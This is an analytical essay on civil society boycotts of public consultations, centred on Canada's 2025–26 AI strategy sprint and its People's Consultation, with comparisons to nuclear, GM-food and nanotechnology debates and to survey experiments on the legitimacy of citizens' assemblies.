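The responses were numerous but not representative. Of the respondents, 52% described themselves as interested Canadians, 19% as representing businesses, and 2% as privacy advocates or legal professionals. Only about 3,100 people gave an age or a location. Of those who gave a location, 7.6% were in Quebec, which has more than a fifth of Canada's population.

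ISED used language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to sort the answers into themes. Its staff checked the output and aimed for a success rate of at least 90%. ISED took some of the summary's text directly from the models. Cohere's chief AI officer sat on the task force, so ISED was using a product from a member's company to summarise the public's views. Nothing suggests that this affected the result, but ISED could easily have chosen another model.

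ISED did not report how many people held each view, so the technology news site BetaKit counted keywords in the entries. *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* reports that language about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and language about harms in 34.6%. The most common word family was "ethics", although only one of the 26 questions contained a word from it. The count cannot show whether someone who mentioned ethics was worried or reassured, but it suggests that respondents did not simply follow the survey's priorities.

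BetaKit could do this because ISED had published the raw answers. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, law professor Scassa praised this openness and thought it should be standard practice, but she found ISED's conclusions rather convenient. Respondents had repeatedly asked for meaningful regulation, while ISED's closing section described a consensus on standards, audits and AI literacy, most of which the government could pursue without a new law.

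### The open letter and its three demands

The critics already distrusted the ministry because of an earlier AI bill. In April 2024, *Joint call for AIDA to be sent back for meaningful public consultation* (2024) asked the government to redraft its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act and complained that a parliamentary committee had rushed its study of the bill. Several signatories had contributed recommendations to that study. The bill lapsed in early 2025 when the government prorogued Parliament, so the critics' participation had produced neither a law nor a better consultation.

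Some of the same people organised the protest against the sprint. McKelvey (2025), in *Public opposition to 30 AI Sprint / People's Consultation on AI*, asked other academics to sign an open letter on 24 October, a week before the deadline. The letter, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*, contained three demands:

- Extend the deadline to 2 February 2026.
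- Make the task force more representative and better equipped to deal with the threats that AI poses to people and communities.
- Rewrite the survey to remove its bias.

The signatories listed ten kinds of harm, including discriminatory hiring software, sexual deepfakes and the water use of data centres. They accepted that AI might be useful in some cases, and asked whether deploying it "justifies the cost". This "whether" question is harder to put to the public than whether to finish a reactor, because the answer may differ for each use of AI. The signatories argued that people needed more than 30 days to answer it properly. They refused to "participate in and validate" a process whose outcome they believed the government had already decided.

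Some later accounts exaggerated the number of organisations involved. The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group (ICLMG, 2026) wrote of 160 civil society organisations, but 41 signed, including Amnesty International's two Canadian sections and the digital rights group OpenMedia. The other signatories were individuals, many of them academics. The Privacy and Access Council of Canada's *“National Sprint” on AI Strategy* (2025) gives a similar breakdown.

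Solomon is not known to have replied to the letter. The government did not extend the deadline, and ISED left the controversy out of its summary, as Scassa points out. The closest thing to a response came months later, when BetaKit asked the minister's office about the keyword count. A spokesperson said the government was continuing to strengthen its engagement with underrepresented groups and regions.

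The government's case for the short deadline looks weak in hindsight. ISED published its summary in February 2026, about three months after the consultation closed, and the strategy came out on 4 June. If the government had accepted the February deadline and ISED had worked at the same speed, the summary would have been ready in early May and the strategy might have appeared a little later than it did. But in October the government still planned to finish by the end of the year, so an extension would have looked much harder to accommodate.

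### A boycott with at least one exception

OpenMedia signed the letter but also submitted written recommendations to both ministers and the task force on 5 November, five days after the deadline. The recommendations, which Fung lists in *Canada’s Consultation for AI Strategy Sidelines Public Interest*, included legal safeguards before companies release new models, environmental assessments of data centres, and a new public consultation on harms and risks. OpenMedia attached its own survey, which had drawn 3,020 responses.

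No other signatory is known to have done the same. If many had, "rejection under protest" would be a better name, but on the available evidence it was a boycott with one exception, and Scassa also calls it a boycott. The boycott came late, as the organisers were still collecting signatures in the consultation's last week. The organisers also sent their letter to the ministers and the task force, so ISED may have counted it among the nearly 300 extra submissions.

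Other critics of the sprint took part anyway. The Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE) had a representative on the task force but objected that the government had excluded other unions and independent researchers. CUPE's *Submission to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada* (2025) begins with additional questions that the union wanted the strategy to address. One of its local branches signed the open letter, but the national union did not. The signatories therefore overstated their support when they wrote that "Canadian civil society" declined to participate.

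The boycott probably did little damage to the official record. ISED's summary has a section on submissions from non-governmental organisations, which asked for independent audits, protection of marginalised groups, and a role for unions and Indigenous peoples in research. Much of this overlaps with the letter. The government may have missed details the boycotting experts could have supplied, but it heard the main objections.

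### The People's Consultation on AI

The organisers launched their counter-consultation, the People's Consultation on AI, on 21 January 2026. According to Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI launched as antidote to Canada’s 30-day rapid sprint* (2026), people could write a basic submission, write an advanced one that drew on expertise in AI or another field, or hold a small gathering in their community. The website offered background material and guides for running discussions.

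Submissions were due by 15 March, but the organisers extended the deadline to 23 March. In their open letter, they had promised to make the submissions available on 2 February, the day they wanted the official consultation to end, but they opened their own process less than two weeks before that date. Their delay supports the complaint that 30 days is too short for groups with few staff. It also suggests that some of these groups would have struggled to meet the 2 February deadline the organisers demanded from the government.

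The People's Consultation on AI received 65 submissions, according to Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds*. Some were expert papers, such as *Submission to the People's Consultation on AI* (2026), which Kim, Rajani and Bailey wrote for the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund. Others came out of group discussions. *Submission to People's Consultation on AI* (2026), from Telecommunities Canada, an association of community networks, summarises members' online answers and a video call.

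The submissions dealt with different problems. A parents' group in Vancouver objected that public debate treats AI as inevitable. Several discussed a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had deactivated the attacker's ChatGPT account over violent activity but had not told the police. ICLMG proposed an independent regulator and bans on uses such as social scoring and reading emotions in workplaces. It also wanted someone other than the AI minister or the industry ministry to run future consultations.

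The organisers published the submissions and emailed them to federal officials, including the clerks of parliamentary committees and staff at the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister. The submissions probably came too late to influence the strategy much. By the time BetaKit linked to them, Solomon had told another news outlet that the strategy was "ready to go".

### The organisers' tests, applied to both consultations

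The organisers criticised the sprint for its short deadline, unrepresentative task force and slanted questions. Their own consultation gives people more time to respond, but it is not clearly more representative or less slanted.

| Test | National sprint | People's Consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | 30 days | Two months, with the extension |
| Who ran it | A ministry that promotes industry, with a task force drawn largely from business and universities | Civil liberties and digital rights groups, with academics |
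| Starting point | How to adopt AI, build companies and gain trust | Whether and how to adopt AI, in response to the "threats" it poses |
| Participation | Over 11,300 respondents | 65 submissions |
| Information about participants | Overall figures, with gaps on age, place and sector | The individual submissions, but no known overall profile |

Both consultations were open to anyone who chose to respond, so neither can show what Canadians as a whole think. The People's Consultation had fewer than half as many submissions as the letter had signatories, though the comparison is a little unfair because McKelvey had told people that signing did not commit them to take part, and a single submission could speak for a whole group. The organisers had argued that the sprint shut out the people most affected by AI, but there is little evidence that their own process reached many of those people directly,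 as opposed to organisations that work on their behalf.

The framing of the People's Consultation was also slanted, in the opposite direction from the official survey. In the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association's press release, *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI Today*, the organisers wrote that the submissions would help civil society respond to "the threats posed by AI". A person who mainly wanted AI to shorten hospital waiting times might have felt as unwelcome there as a sceptic did in the official survey. The organisers were also misleading when they wrote that AI was assessing the official survey responses "rather than public officials", since ISED says that people reviewed the results.

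The submissions are still a useful collection of arguments and experiences. A legal argument for banning emotion recognition at work is no weaker because few people submitted one. But the results do not justify the name "People's Consultation" if it suggests that they represent public opinion.

### Counter-consultation as a tactic

The Canadian process was more of a counter-consultation than the Dutch critics' conference on genetically modified food or the French opponents' evening meeting on nanotechnology. Its organizers issued an open call for submissions, gave people two months to respond and published what they received.

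This tactic has some advantages over a simple boycott. Critics who run their own consultation are harder to dismiss as people who refuse to talk. They can also ask the question that the official process left out. Unlike the protesters who blocked French meetings, they don't prevent anyone else from being heard.

The disadvantages of running a separate consultation are mostly practical. Organisers need time and money, and a low response can look embarrassing beside the official one. The government also has no duty to consider the results, whereas ISED had promised to use the sprint's responses in drafting the strategy and had to account for them in a public summary. The Canadians could have reduced this problem by also submitting their material officially, under protest, as OpenMedia did, but the government could then have counted them as participants, which they wanted to avoid.

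The government claimed public support even without that number. In the introduction to the new strategy, Solomon cited more than 11,000 submissions and wrote that the strategy "reflects their voices". He did not mention the open letter or the People's Consultation.

### "AI for All"

*Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, from ISED, is titled "AI for All". Its first pillar, on protecting Canadians and democracy, promises modern privacy and online safety laws. The strategy also aims to raise the share of businesses that use AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. The government calls trust the strategy's "north star", mainly because people who distrust AI are less likely to use it.

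The strategy cites research in which 36% of Canadians thought AI was harmful to society and 34% thought it was good. ISED treats low trust and low literacy as the main constraints on adoption. The signatories had seen similar distrust as a reason to ask whether AI was worth adopting, and the government did not change its position on that central question.

It did not accept the demand for broad regulation either. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the strategy contains no comprehensive AI law and confirms that the government is not planning one for now. NUPGE, a federation of public sector unions, complains in *Dangerous gaps in federal government AI strategy* that the strategy also lacks stronger employment standards to stop employers from using AI to spy on workers.

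CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, had taken part in the sprint and was more satisfied. *CIPPIC's Initial Analysis of Canada's AI Strategy* welcomes commitments on computing power, skills and open-source AI, and notes that many of them match positions the clinic had submitted. Some of this agreement probably predates CIPPIC's submission, because the government was already committed to more computing power and skills when it launched the sprint. The overlap is therefore only limited evidence that critics gained more by taking part.

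The first pillar's emphasis on protection is also hard to trace to the protest. People who answered the official survey had asked for safeguards too, and the Tumbler Ridge shooting had put pressure on Solomon to deal with AI safety.

### A longer consultation and a new council

The next official consultation was slower, running from 23 July to 23 September 2026. The government asked the public about AI transparency, including how to identify AI-generated content, record serious incidents and track AI agents. People could answer an anonymous survey or send an email. ISED's *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026) links to a discussion paper and states that AI tools may process the responses and that a report on them will follow.

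The two-month period was twice as long as the sprint but half the four months that the signatories had wanted in 2025, and much of it fell in the summer holidays. The protest most plausibly influenced this change, more than any other, because ISED had received heavy criticism for the earlier deadline. But ISED has not said why it allowed more time, and it also had less reason to hurry because the subject was narrower and the strategy was already published.

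The change was enough for at least one former boycotter, OpenMedia, to take part and publish extensive recommendations (OpenMedia, 2026). That fits its position in 2025, when it objected to how the government was consulting but still wanted to influence the policy. However, the new consultation did not reopen the question of whether to promote AI adoption.

The signatories' demand for a different task force had even less visible effect. The government added a Black member, the law student, during the sprint, but Scassa attributes this to a separate letter from Black academics and scholars. They had pointed out that the task force had no Black representative even though AI systems can discriminate by race. This is the clearest case of a protest that changed the process. The academics and scholars had made one specific request that the government could meet in days, while the open letter's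 signatories had asked for a new balance of interests across the whole group.

On 2 October 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney launched another advisory body on the strategy's development, the National Council on Artificial Intelligence. *Carney names new council to advise Ottawa on AI* (Kervin, 2026) describes its members as researchers, executives, investors and public-sector leaders. Later that month a campaign called AI by All published another open letter, *Canada’s National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*. The campaigners had sorted the members by sector and found nobody clearly designated to represent civil society. The official announcement named no dedicated seats for labour, disability groups or Indigenous peoples.

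A member without such a label may still know these communities well, so the count does not prove that the council will ignore them. Critics had made much the same complaint about the task force a year earlier, but this time the campaigners did not announce a boycott. They welcomed the council's broad remit and asked for permanent seats on it and a separate process for Indigenous participation, which First Nations, Inuit and Métis governments would help design.

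## What refusal changed: decisions, procedures and public trust

None of the refusals in the table clearly reversed a decision on a technology or project. They changed the meetings much more often. The table excludes South Korea's 2017 deliberation because the anti-nuclear groups threatened to leave but stayed.

| Consultation | Form of refusal | Main grievance | Organiser's response | Effect on the decision | Effect on the procedure |
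|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany 1991–93, modified crops | Walkout | Heavy workload, little trust in the draft conclusions | Held the final conference anyway | None visible | None visible |
| Netherlands 2001, modified food | Walkout, rival conference | Debate neglected the "whether" question | Had already made some concessions; carried on | None visible | None after the walkout |
| France 2005–06, Flamanville reactor | Boycott | Organisers removed a passage about a classified document | Carried on | None | Two meetings cancelled |
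| Britain 2007, nuclear power | Walkout | Ministers had already decided | Held the meetings the next day | None | None |
| France 2009–10, nanotechnology | Boycott, disruption, walkout | Debate came after the main investments | Guards, identity checks, webcasts | None visible | Open meetings gave way to closed ones |
| Britain 2010, modified food | Two resignations | Bias and a narrow question | Denied bias; a new minister then ended the dialogue | None known | Dialogue stopped |
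| France 2013, synthetic biology | Disruption | Opposition to the technology itself | Suspended the forum | None known | No further sessions |
| France 2013, Cigéo waste repository | Boycott, disruption, walkout | Parliament had already chosen deep disposal | Extended the debate by two months | At most a small part in the pilot phase | Online debates and a citizens' conference |
| South Korea 2019–21, spent fuel | Boycott, disruption | Critics and neighbouring Ulsan had no say | Replaced the chair and carried on | None | Three briefings cancelled |
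| France 2022–23, new reactors | Walkout, disruption | Senate voted during the debate | Changed the subject of the last three weeks | None | Meetings lost, new closing theme |
| Canada 2025–26, AI strategy | Boycott, counter-consultation | Short deadline, slanted survey | Kept the deadline | None visible | Longer consultation the next year, possibly in response |
| South Korea 2026, nuclear power | Boycott by environmental groups, suspension by pro-nuclear experts | A formality (groups); too short a time horizon (experts) | Chose the missing experts itself; offered the others a compromise | Not yet known | One debate became a briefing |

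### Why the decisions stood

The lack of a reversal is stronger evidence because the selection of cases favours conflict. If boycotts often stopped reactors or waste repositories, at least one example should have turned up among disputes this well documented. Some successes could still be missing, because a ministry that drops a plan for fear of a boycott may never announce a consultation that would leave a record.

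Larger policy changes followed several of the disputes, but each had a more likely cause than the refusal to take part. Supermarkets and nearly all German political parties turned against genetically modified crops. A judge made the British government consult again on nuclear power, and the French safety regulator questioned Cigéo's timetable before anyone blocked a meeting. France had already planned its register of nanomaterials, and South Korean nuclear policy changed with new presidents and new electricity forecasts.

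Groups that left a consultation could usually withhold only their presence and approval, and most governments proceeded without either. The judge, the regulator, the supermarkets and the voters had more leverage because each could withhold something that a government or company needed.

Taking part in a consultation seldom reversed a decision. The Dutch cabinet declined to assess the need for genetically modified food, and Canada kept its plan to speed up AI adoption. The clearest exception is South Korea in 2017, when President Moon dropped his campaign promise to halt two reactors because the citizens consulted had voted to finish them. The lack of reversals after boycotts therefore doesn't show that the groups would have achieved more by staying.

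### What happened to the meetings

In eight of the twelve consultations, the organisers cancelled meetings, changed their format or subject, or stopped altogether. These eight include all five consultations that were disrupted.

Only three of the seven without disruption changed in this way. One was the Flamanville debate, where the evidence that the boycott caused the cancellations comes from a group hostile to such debates. The other two were the British food dialogue and the South Korean deliberation of 2026. In both, the people who left had roles the organiser had created for them, as members of a steering group or as experts for one side, so their absence was visible.

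The changes often did little to help the opponents. In the nanotechnology debate the organisers made the meetings less open, and organisers in South Korea mostly cancelled briefings for residents. The Cigéo debate is the best example of a useful change, because the new citizens' conference discussed whether to build the repository at all. The Cigéo debate was also the only one of the twelve in which the organisers moved the closing date after a refusal.

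Organisers gave way most readily on small, specific requests, such as revising the Dutch video and adding a member to Canada's AI task force. Neither change was a response to a refusal. No organiser is known to have rewritten the main question because a group had left.

### Cases that fit badly

The people who resigned from the British food dialogue came closest to complete success, since the dialogue ended within months. But a change of government probably helped to end it, and its end is not known to have changed policy on genetically modified food.

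The Cigéo repository project added a pilot phase after the blockades, but the protesters had not asked for one, and the pilot phase later strengthened the case for authorising the repository.

The German environmental groups are an exception among critics with a formal role, because the final conference went ahead after they left. This may be because they left after the experts had written their reports and the staff had drafted the conclusions.

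The nanotechnology debate adds a further complication, because its opponents may have helped to bring it about with their earlier protests in Grenoble.

Twelve consultations are too few for statistical analysis, and they are not independent. Five are French, and the CNDP organised four of those, so any apparent general pattern may partly reflect how that one institution works. All six countries are fairly wealthy democracies, where people can boycott a consultation without much personal risk. A refusal in a country that jails its critics could have quite different effects.

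Participants also wrote much of the record. Campaigners have reason to exaggerate what their refusal achieved, and organisers have reason to claim that the process worked anyway, so the most credible statements are those that went against the writer's interest. In the nanotechnology debate, for example, opponents admitted that the technology was still advancing, and the CNDP admitted that the state had made some decisions beforehand.

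### Biotechnology companies leave the IAASTD

Companies have walked out too. The International Assessment of Agricultural Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD) was meant to do for hunger and poverty what the UN's climate panel does for global warming. The World Bank and the United Nations launched it after the 2002 Johannesburg summit, and it lasted four years and cost about 10 million dollars (Meunier, 2008, *Les semenciers se retirent de la lutte contre la faim*). It was an expert assessment rather than a public consultation, but it resembled a stakeholder dialogue because companies helped to write it. A scientist from the seed and pesticide company Syngenta was an original co-author of the report's synthesis on biotechnology.

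GMWatch, a site that campaigns against modified crops, reported in *How the science media failed the IAASTD* that Syngenta and its competitor Monsanto resigned in October 2007. The news spread in January 2008. Adam (2008), writing in The Guardian, said the chemical company BASF had also left. The draft report had highlighted the risks of modified crops, including possible problems for developing countries.

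The companies gave no public reasons of their own, but their industry association, CropLife International, spoke for them. In Nature's *Deserting the hungry?* (2008), a spokesman called the withdrawal "a most reluctant decision". Meunier quotes the association as saying that the companies were worried about the direction of the project and felt their contribution had not been properly taken into account. GMWatch instead says they left because they were making no progress with their case for modified crops.

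These explanations are compatible, since people who fail to persuade a group often feel that it has not listened. The dispute closely resembles the German one of 1993, with the sides reversed. The companies should be judged by the same standard as the environmental groups, who had complained of unfair drafts, both on whether they left to avoid an argument they had lost and on how seriously to take their complaint.

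The assessment went ahead without the companies. In April 2008 the IAASTD released a report that called for radical change in agriculture to "serve the poor and hungry". There is no sign that the resignations softened the report.

The effect of the companies' withdrawal on the report's standing is harder to judge. *IAASTD Report Calls for Radical Change in Agriculture* (2008), a notice from ISAAA, which promotes biotechnology, said that CropLife had not endorsed the report. The withdrawal therefore gave sceptics a simple reason to doubt the report. But it also damaged the companies' own position, because *Nature*'s editorial argued that they were wrong to withdraw. GMWatch maintained that they had been a very small part of the process. Most of these commentators already had a position on modified crops, and nobody appears to have measured whether governments or the public trusted the report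 less after the companies left.

### How the public reacts when a government ignores an assembly

The national cases are not much better as evidence on public trust. Pollsters questioned people during the Dutch debate and near the Cigéo site, but they could not compare them with similar people who had never heard of the refusal. Survey experiments solve this problem by randomly assigning respondents different descriptions of the same decision, so any consistent difference in their answers must come from the description.

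Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, tested what happens when a government ignores a citizens' assembly. Their 3,102 respondents lived in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. Some read an invented newspaper article in which fifty randomly selected citizens recommended two ways to spend 10 million euros on transport, and the government followed both recommendations, one or neither. Others read that the government had decided without an assembly.

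In this experiment, when the government followed both of the citizens' assembly's recommendations, respondents rated the process 0.64 points fairer on a seven-point scale than when the government decided without an assembly, and they were 0.45 points more willing to accept the decision. When it followed neither, the fairness rating was 0.64 points lower than with no assembly, acceptance was 0.53 points lower, and trust in the government was about a quarter of a point lower.

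Following only one of the two recommendations also seemed to lower support slightly, by 0.15 to 0.32 points. Van Dijk and Lefevere treat this result as exploratory, but it matters because partial adoption is common. They cite an OECD count of 55 assemblies, in which governments carried out all the recommendations in roughly 40% of cases, some in roughly 50% and none in roughly 10%.

An Irish experiment produced a milder result. In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) asked 1,309 people whether Ireland should introduce a basic income of 200 euros a week, then told all of them that the final decision had gone against their wishes. This tests legitimacy where it is hardest to achieve, since people who get what they want rarely complain about the procedure. Some respondents read that a citizens' assembly had agreed with the final decision, others that it had agreed with them and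 been overruled, and the rest that there had been no assembly.

| Compared with a decision without an assembly | Fairness (0–10) | Acceptance (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly's advice followed | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Assembly's advice overruled | +0.45 | +0.14 (not statistically significant) |

An assembly made an unwelcome decision easier to accept, mainly when the decision matched its advice. But people were no more dissatisfied when an assembly was overruled than when none was consulted. A referendum had a larger effect than an assembly, whether the assembly's advice was followed or overruled. Compared with a decision by parliament, it raised ratings of fairness by about 1.5 points and acceptance by about 1.2.

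Several differences between the two experiments might explain why only the Flemish respondents reacted badly. In Flanders, the same government set up the assembly and then ignored it, which looks more like a broken promise. Irish respondents had seen the state follow only some of the advice from real assemblies, so they may have expected less. The Flemish sample also came from a volunteer panel with too many older, male and highly educated people, although that alone would not obviously produce the difference.

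Germann and colleagues also found that the gains came mostly from people with low trust in politicians. These are probably the people most inclined to believe a campaign group that calls a consultation a sham. A boycott could therefore deprive the consultation's organiser of some of the benefit it hoped for, though the experiment did not test this.

### How the public reacts to a biased panel

Critics often say that a consultation includes the wrong people. Germann tested this complaint in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* with 1,308 people in Ireland, again using a decision on basic income that every respondent disliked. The assembly always recommended that decision, but its members either matched the population, included too many university graduates, or included too many people who had initially disagreed with the respondent.

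| Make-up of the assembly | Gain in fairness | Gain in acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the population | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Graduates over-represented by 5 percentage points | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Other side over-represented by 5 percentage points | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Graduates over-represented by 20 percentage points | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Other side over-represented by 20 percentage points | −0.01 | −0.01 |

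A gain of 0.17 is about 60% of a standard deviation, a large effect for a short text about a procedure. A small bias cut the fairness gain roughly in half, and a large bias in opinions removed it.

This finding suggests that a boycott could harm a citizens' assembly even when a lottery chooses the members. If a campaign persuades its supporters to turn down their invitations, the assembly will contain too few of them. The Dutch and South Korean organisers could limit this problem because they balanced their panels by opinion, but Germann notes that few organisers do so. A real bias might also matter less than one in an experiment, because most people never hear about it. The Irish press, for example, hardly mentioned that the country's 2016–2018 assembly had too many educated and better-off members. A boycotting group with good press contacts could publicise such a bias.

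Telling people that an assembly is well designed has not proved effective against such doubts. Már and Gastil (2021) surveyed voters in three American states, who on average were unsure about citizens' assemblies or leaned towards distrusting them. Information about the design did not raise their trust. One result suggested that people trusted an assembly less after learning that it had heard balanced testimony from both sides, perhaps because this reminded them of party politics. Himmelroos, Jäske and Setälä (2025), in *Public trust in advisory mini-publics*, studied 2,992 people in Finland. Details about the organiser and the members' competence made no difference to people's trust, but reading the assembly's recommendations and arguments raised it.

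### The missing experiment on boycotts

Researchers do not seem to have published any experiment in which they told some respondents, but not others, that organised groups had boycotted or endorsed a citizens' assembly. It is therefore unknown how a boycott affects perceived legitimacy, and related experiments can only suggest what the effect might be.

The closest evidence concerns parliamentary hearings. In surveys of more than 9,000 people in Britain, Germany and the United States, researchers varied which groups a parliament had invited to speak about hybrid cars or sugary drinks. Respondents thought the process most legitimate when business groups and environmental or consumer groups came in equal numbers. Their ratings fell by about half a point on a five-point scale when business groups dominated, and by a third of a point when environmental or consumer groups did. Giving the under-represented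 side the policy it wanted generally did not make up for the imbalance.

A boycott by environmental groups would produce the same imbalance, so it might lower a consultation's score by about half a point. But in these surveys the parliament had decided whom to invite. If critics turn down an invitation, people may judge the organiser less harshly and blame the critics instead.

The reaction could also depend on what people already think of the groups. In two British surveys of 1,500 people each, some respondents read that a local council was holding a climate assembly despite opposition from the rival party. Their political leanings tended to matter more to how they judged the assembly. A boycott by Greenpeace might similarly reduce trust among people who like Greenpeace and have little effect on the rest, or even reassure them.

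Losing a citizens' assembly to a boycott may also matter less than organisers fear, because the public accepts other kinds of advice too. *Deliberative, Representative, or Both?* (Graham 2026) compared assemblies with five other kinds of advice in an experiment with 2,376 people and 42 policy issues. Assemblies made decisions seem more legitimate than no advice did, but experts and written consultations had a larger effect. Only opinion polling reduced legitimacy. If this holds outside the experiment, a government that loses an assembly to a boycott could recover much of the lost legitimacy by consulting experts, unless the boycott had made people suspicious of them too.

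All these experiments share a weakness. Respondents read a few paragraphs about an invented or simplified process and answered questions within minutes, but a real boycott can dominate the news for weeks or pass unnoticed.

A direct test would still be easy to run. Researchers could give all respondents the same description of an assembly on AI or nuclear power, and tell a random half that well-known groups had refused to take part. They should also vary the stated reason for refusing, because a group that accuses the minister of having already decided gives people a different cause for doubt than one that opposes the technology.

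## Arguments for and against refusing to take part

Refusals seldom changed decisions, but critics may still have been right to refuse. Some refuse because they expect it to work, and others because they think taking part would be wrong in itself. The arguments also depend on the form of refusal, since a boycott removes only the people who join it, while disruption also stops everyone else from taking part.

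### What critics give away by taking part

In its pamphlet against the French nanotechnology debate, Pièces et Main d'œuvre quoted a motto it attributed to the telephone company France Telecom: "Faire participer, c'est faire accepter." Meyer's *Participating means accepting* (2017) uses a loose English translation in its title, but the French is closer to "getting people to take part is getting them to accept". The motto is a claim about what organisers want, and a critic can believe it without thinking that everyone who attends has been fooled.

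Some sponsors treat participation as approval. Canada's AI minister treated the survey responses this way, although respondents had repeatedly asked for regulation that the national strategy did not contain. Taking part also makes a result harder to reject afterwards, as South Korea's anti-nuclear groups found in 2017. This is a real disadvantage if the process was slanted, but critics who would have celebrated winning a fair process have little reason to complain if they are expected to accept losing it.

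Critics also have limited time. *Science to the rescue or contingent progress?*, a comparison of ten years of British debate about new technologies, notes that many studies found little evidence of citizens' panels influencing policy. Others found that the panels only endorsed an approach officials had already chosen. A small association may reasonably prefer to spend its time on a court case.

People who argue for refusing to take part are not necessarily hostile to discussion. In *Activists' Views of Deliberation*, Levine and Nierras examined why activists sincerely committed to democracy resist organised deliberation. They thought organisers should adapt to the valid criticisms.

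### Young's activist and deliberative democrat

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed the case for refusal in a 2001 essay, *Activist Challenges to Deliberative Democracy* (Portuguese translation, *Desafios ativistas à democracia deliberativa*, 2014). The essay is a dialogue between an invented deliberative democrat and an invented activist. The democrat thinks opponents should give each other reasons and look for an agreement everyone can accept. The activist thinks such discussions usually favour the powerful in an unequal society. He pickets, boycotts and sometimes interrupts meetings, but rejects violence against people and serious damage to property.

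The activist's first argument is about exclusion. Powerful people deliberate in closed rooms, as trade officials did at the World Trade Organization's 1999 meeting in Seattle, so citizens who care about justice should protest outside or even try to stop the meeting. The democrat can easily agree, because secret talks are undemocratic however politely people conduct them, and would probably join the protest.

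Opening consultations to everyone does not satisfy the activist, because people with money, time and connections still dominate. In 1990 Oregon held 46 community meetings on which treatments its health programme for poor people should cover. *Deliberation Before the Revolution* (Archon Fung, 2005) reports that 70% of the 1,003 participants worked in health or mental health care, and only 9.4% had no medical insurance. The democrat replies that critics should take part and persuade the organisers to recruit the missing people, since protest alone does not create a better process. Fung's view of Oregon supports her, because he thinks the organisers would probably have listened to a good case for choosing participants at random.

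The third objection is closest to the disputes over the "whether" question. In Young's example, a county welfare office invites an anti-poverty group to join an advisory board after the US Congress has cut welfare rights. The board can discuss where to put offices and how to run childcare support, but not how many offices to open or who qualifies for the support. The group declines and puts pressure on the state legislature instead. The democrat calls this uncooperative and counterproductive, but Young thinks the democrat has no adequate answer to the objection. Young proposes creating forums outside official policymaking, and often opposed to it, where people can question the basic arrangements.

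Young's argument needs some limit, because almost every public body works within rules that someone else made. The welfare group's refusal is convincing largely because the group took its demand to the legislature, which could meet it. By the same reasoning, opponents of deep disposal in France had reason to bypass the debate on Cigéo and lobby parliament, which had chosen that method. The Canadian government, however, could have added the "whether" question to its AI survey, so critics there had more reason to press the organisers before leaving.

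The activist's last objection is that even a free and inclusive forum may rest on assumptions that nobody notices. Young mentions debates on greenhouse gases, in which countries argued over who should cut emissions but rarely doubted that a good life includes air conditioning and a car for every family. People can sincerely agree on such terms and still help keep an unjust arrangement in place. Young gives the democrat no real reply and says that deliberative theory needs a better account of ideology.

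In *Why Can't We Have It All?*, Robertson (2001) asks whether activists who refuse to take part would also refuse to deliberate with oppressed people and their allies, since such a discussion seems a good place to uncover hidden assumptions. Activists can share those assumptions even if they stay outside.

Robertson also denies that citizens must choose between the two roles. Her example is Carol Moseley Braun, then the only black US senator, who fought the renewal of a patent on an insignia that included the Confederate flag. Moseley Braun argued that the symbol was racist and threatened to block Senate business, and the renewal failed after a three-hour debate. But a local association lacks a senator's vote and right to speak, and threatening to leave may be the only pressure it can apply from inside.

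### Who decides what the issue is

Brian Wynne, who later resigned from the British food dialogue, thought the problem with consultations often starts before anyone is invited to take part. In *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science* (2006), he gives the example of nuclear power in the 1970s. Experts defined its risk as deaths from the radiation that power stations routinely release. They found this risk smaller than that of driving and concluded that worried people had misunderstood the science. Their definition left out long-lived waste, uranium mining, nuclear weapons, civil liberties and how many more stations would follow.

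According to Wynne, officials later also reduced the debate over genetically modified crops to whether they were safe, when the public issue was whether to have them and, if so, on what conditions. Better information cannot settle this kind of disagreement, because the critics are asking a different question. Friendlier dialogue cannot settle it either if the institutions never examine their own assumptions.

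However, somebody has to set the question. The subject of the French nanotechnology debate was so broad that its organisers thought it had put people off. Critics set questions too, as the Canadian counter-consultation did when it started from the "threats" of AI. Wehling, who shares much of Wynne's criticism, accepts that even better formats would be partly sponsored and organised. A sponsor's choice of question is therefore a weak reason to refuse, but it is a stronger one if participants cannot change the question or if the sponsor ignores them when they raise another.

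Participants can sometimes go beyond the official question. Dutch citizens kept asking what modified foods were good for, although the organisers had asked mainly about the conditions under which they would be acceptable. But the cabinet then declined to adopt the assessment of need that the organisers' committee recommended. Wynne's criticism therefore still applies in a weaker form, since citizens may be free to raise a question that officials feel no duty to answer.

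### Why interest groups join, stay out or undermine a forum

Some groups refuse to take part for reasons other than principle. In *Public deliberation and interest organisations*, Hendriks (2004) studied companies, advocacy groups, government agencies and professionals together because they all want a particular policy from the state. In a 2006 comparison, Hendriks found that such groups mostly support a citizens' forum when they have something to gain from arguing in public.

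Hendriks's earlier study of the Sydney jury on drink containers helps explain this. Taking part gives campaigners who rely on public argument an audience, but a company that can already talk to the minister gains less and risks a public defeat. Citizens' panels also tend to favour environmental and social protection, so Hendriks thinks it unsurprising that the business groups were the ones to leave.

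Groups on both sides had doubts about the jury. They asked why the organisers were involving people with no knowledge of the issue, and wanted more time for their own presentations, although the format gave most of the time to the jurors' questions. The organisers put the groups and the experts on procedure on separate advisory committees, which made the groups feel shut out. The organisers made significant changes to meet the groups' concerns, but the companies left anyway.

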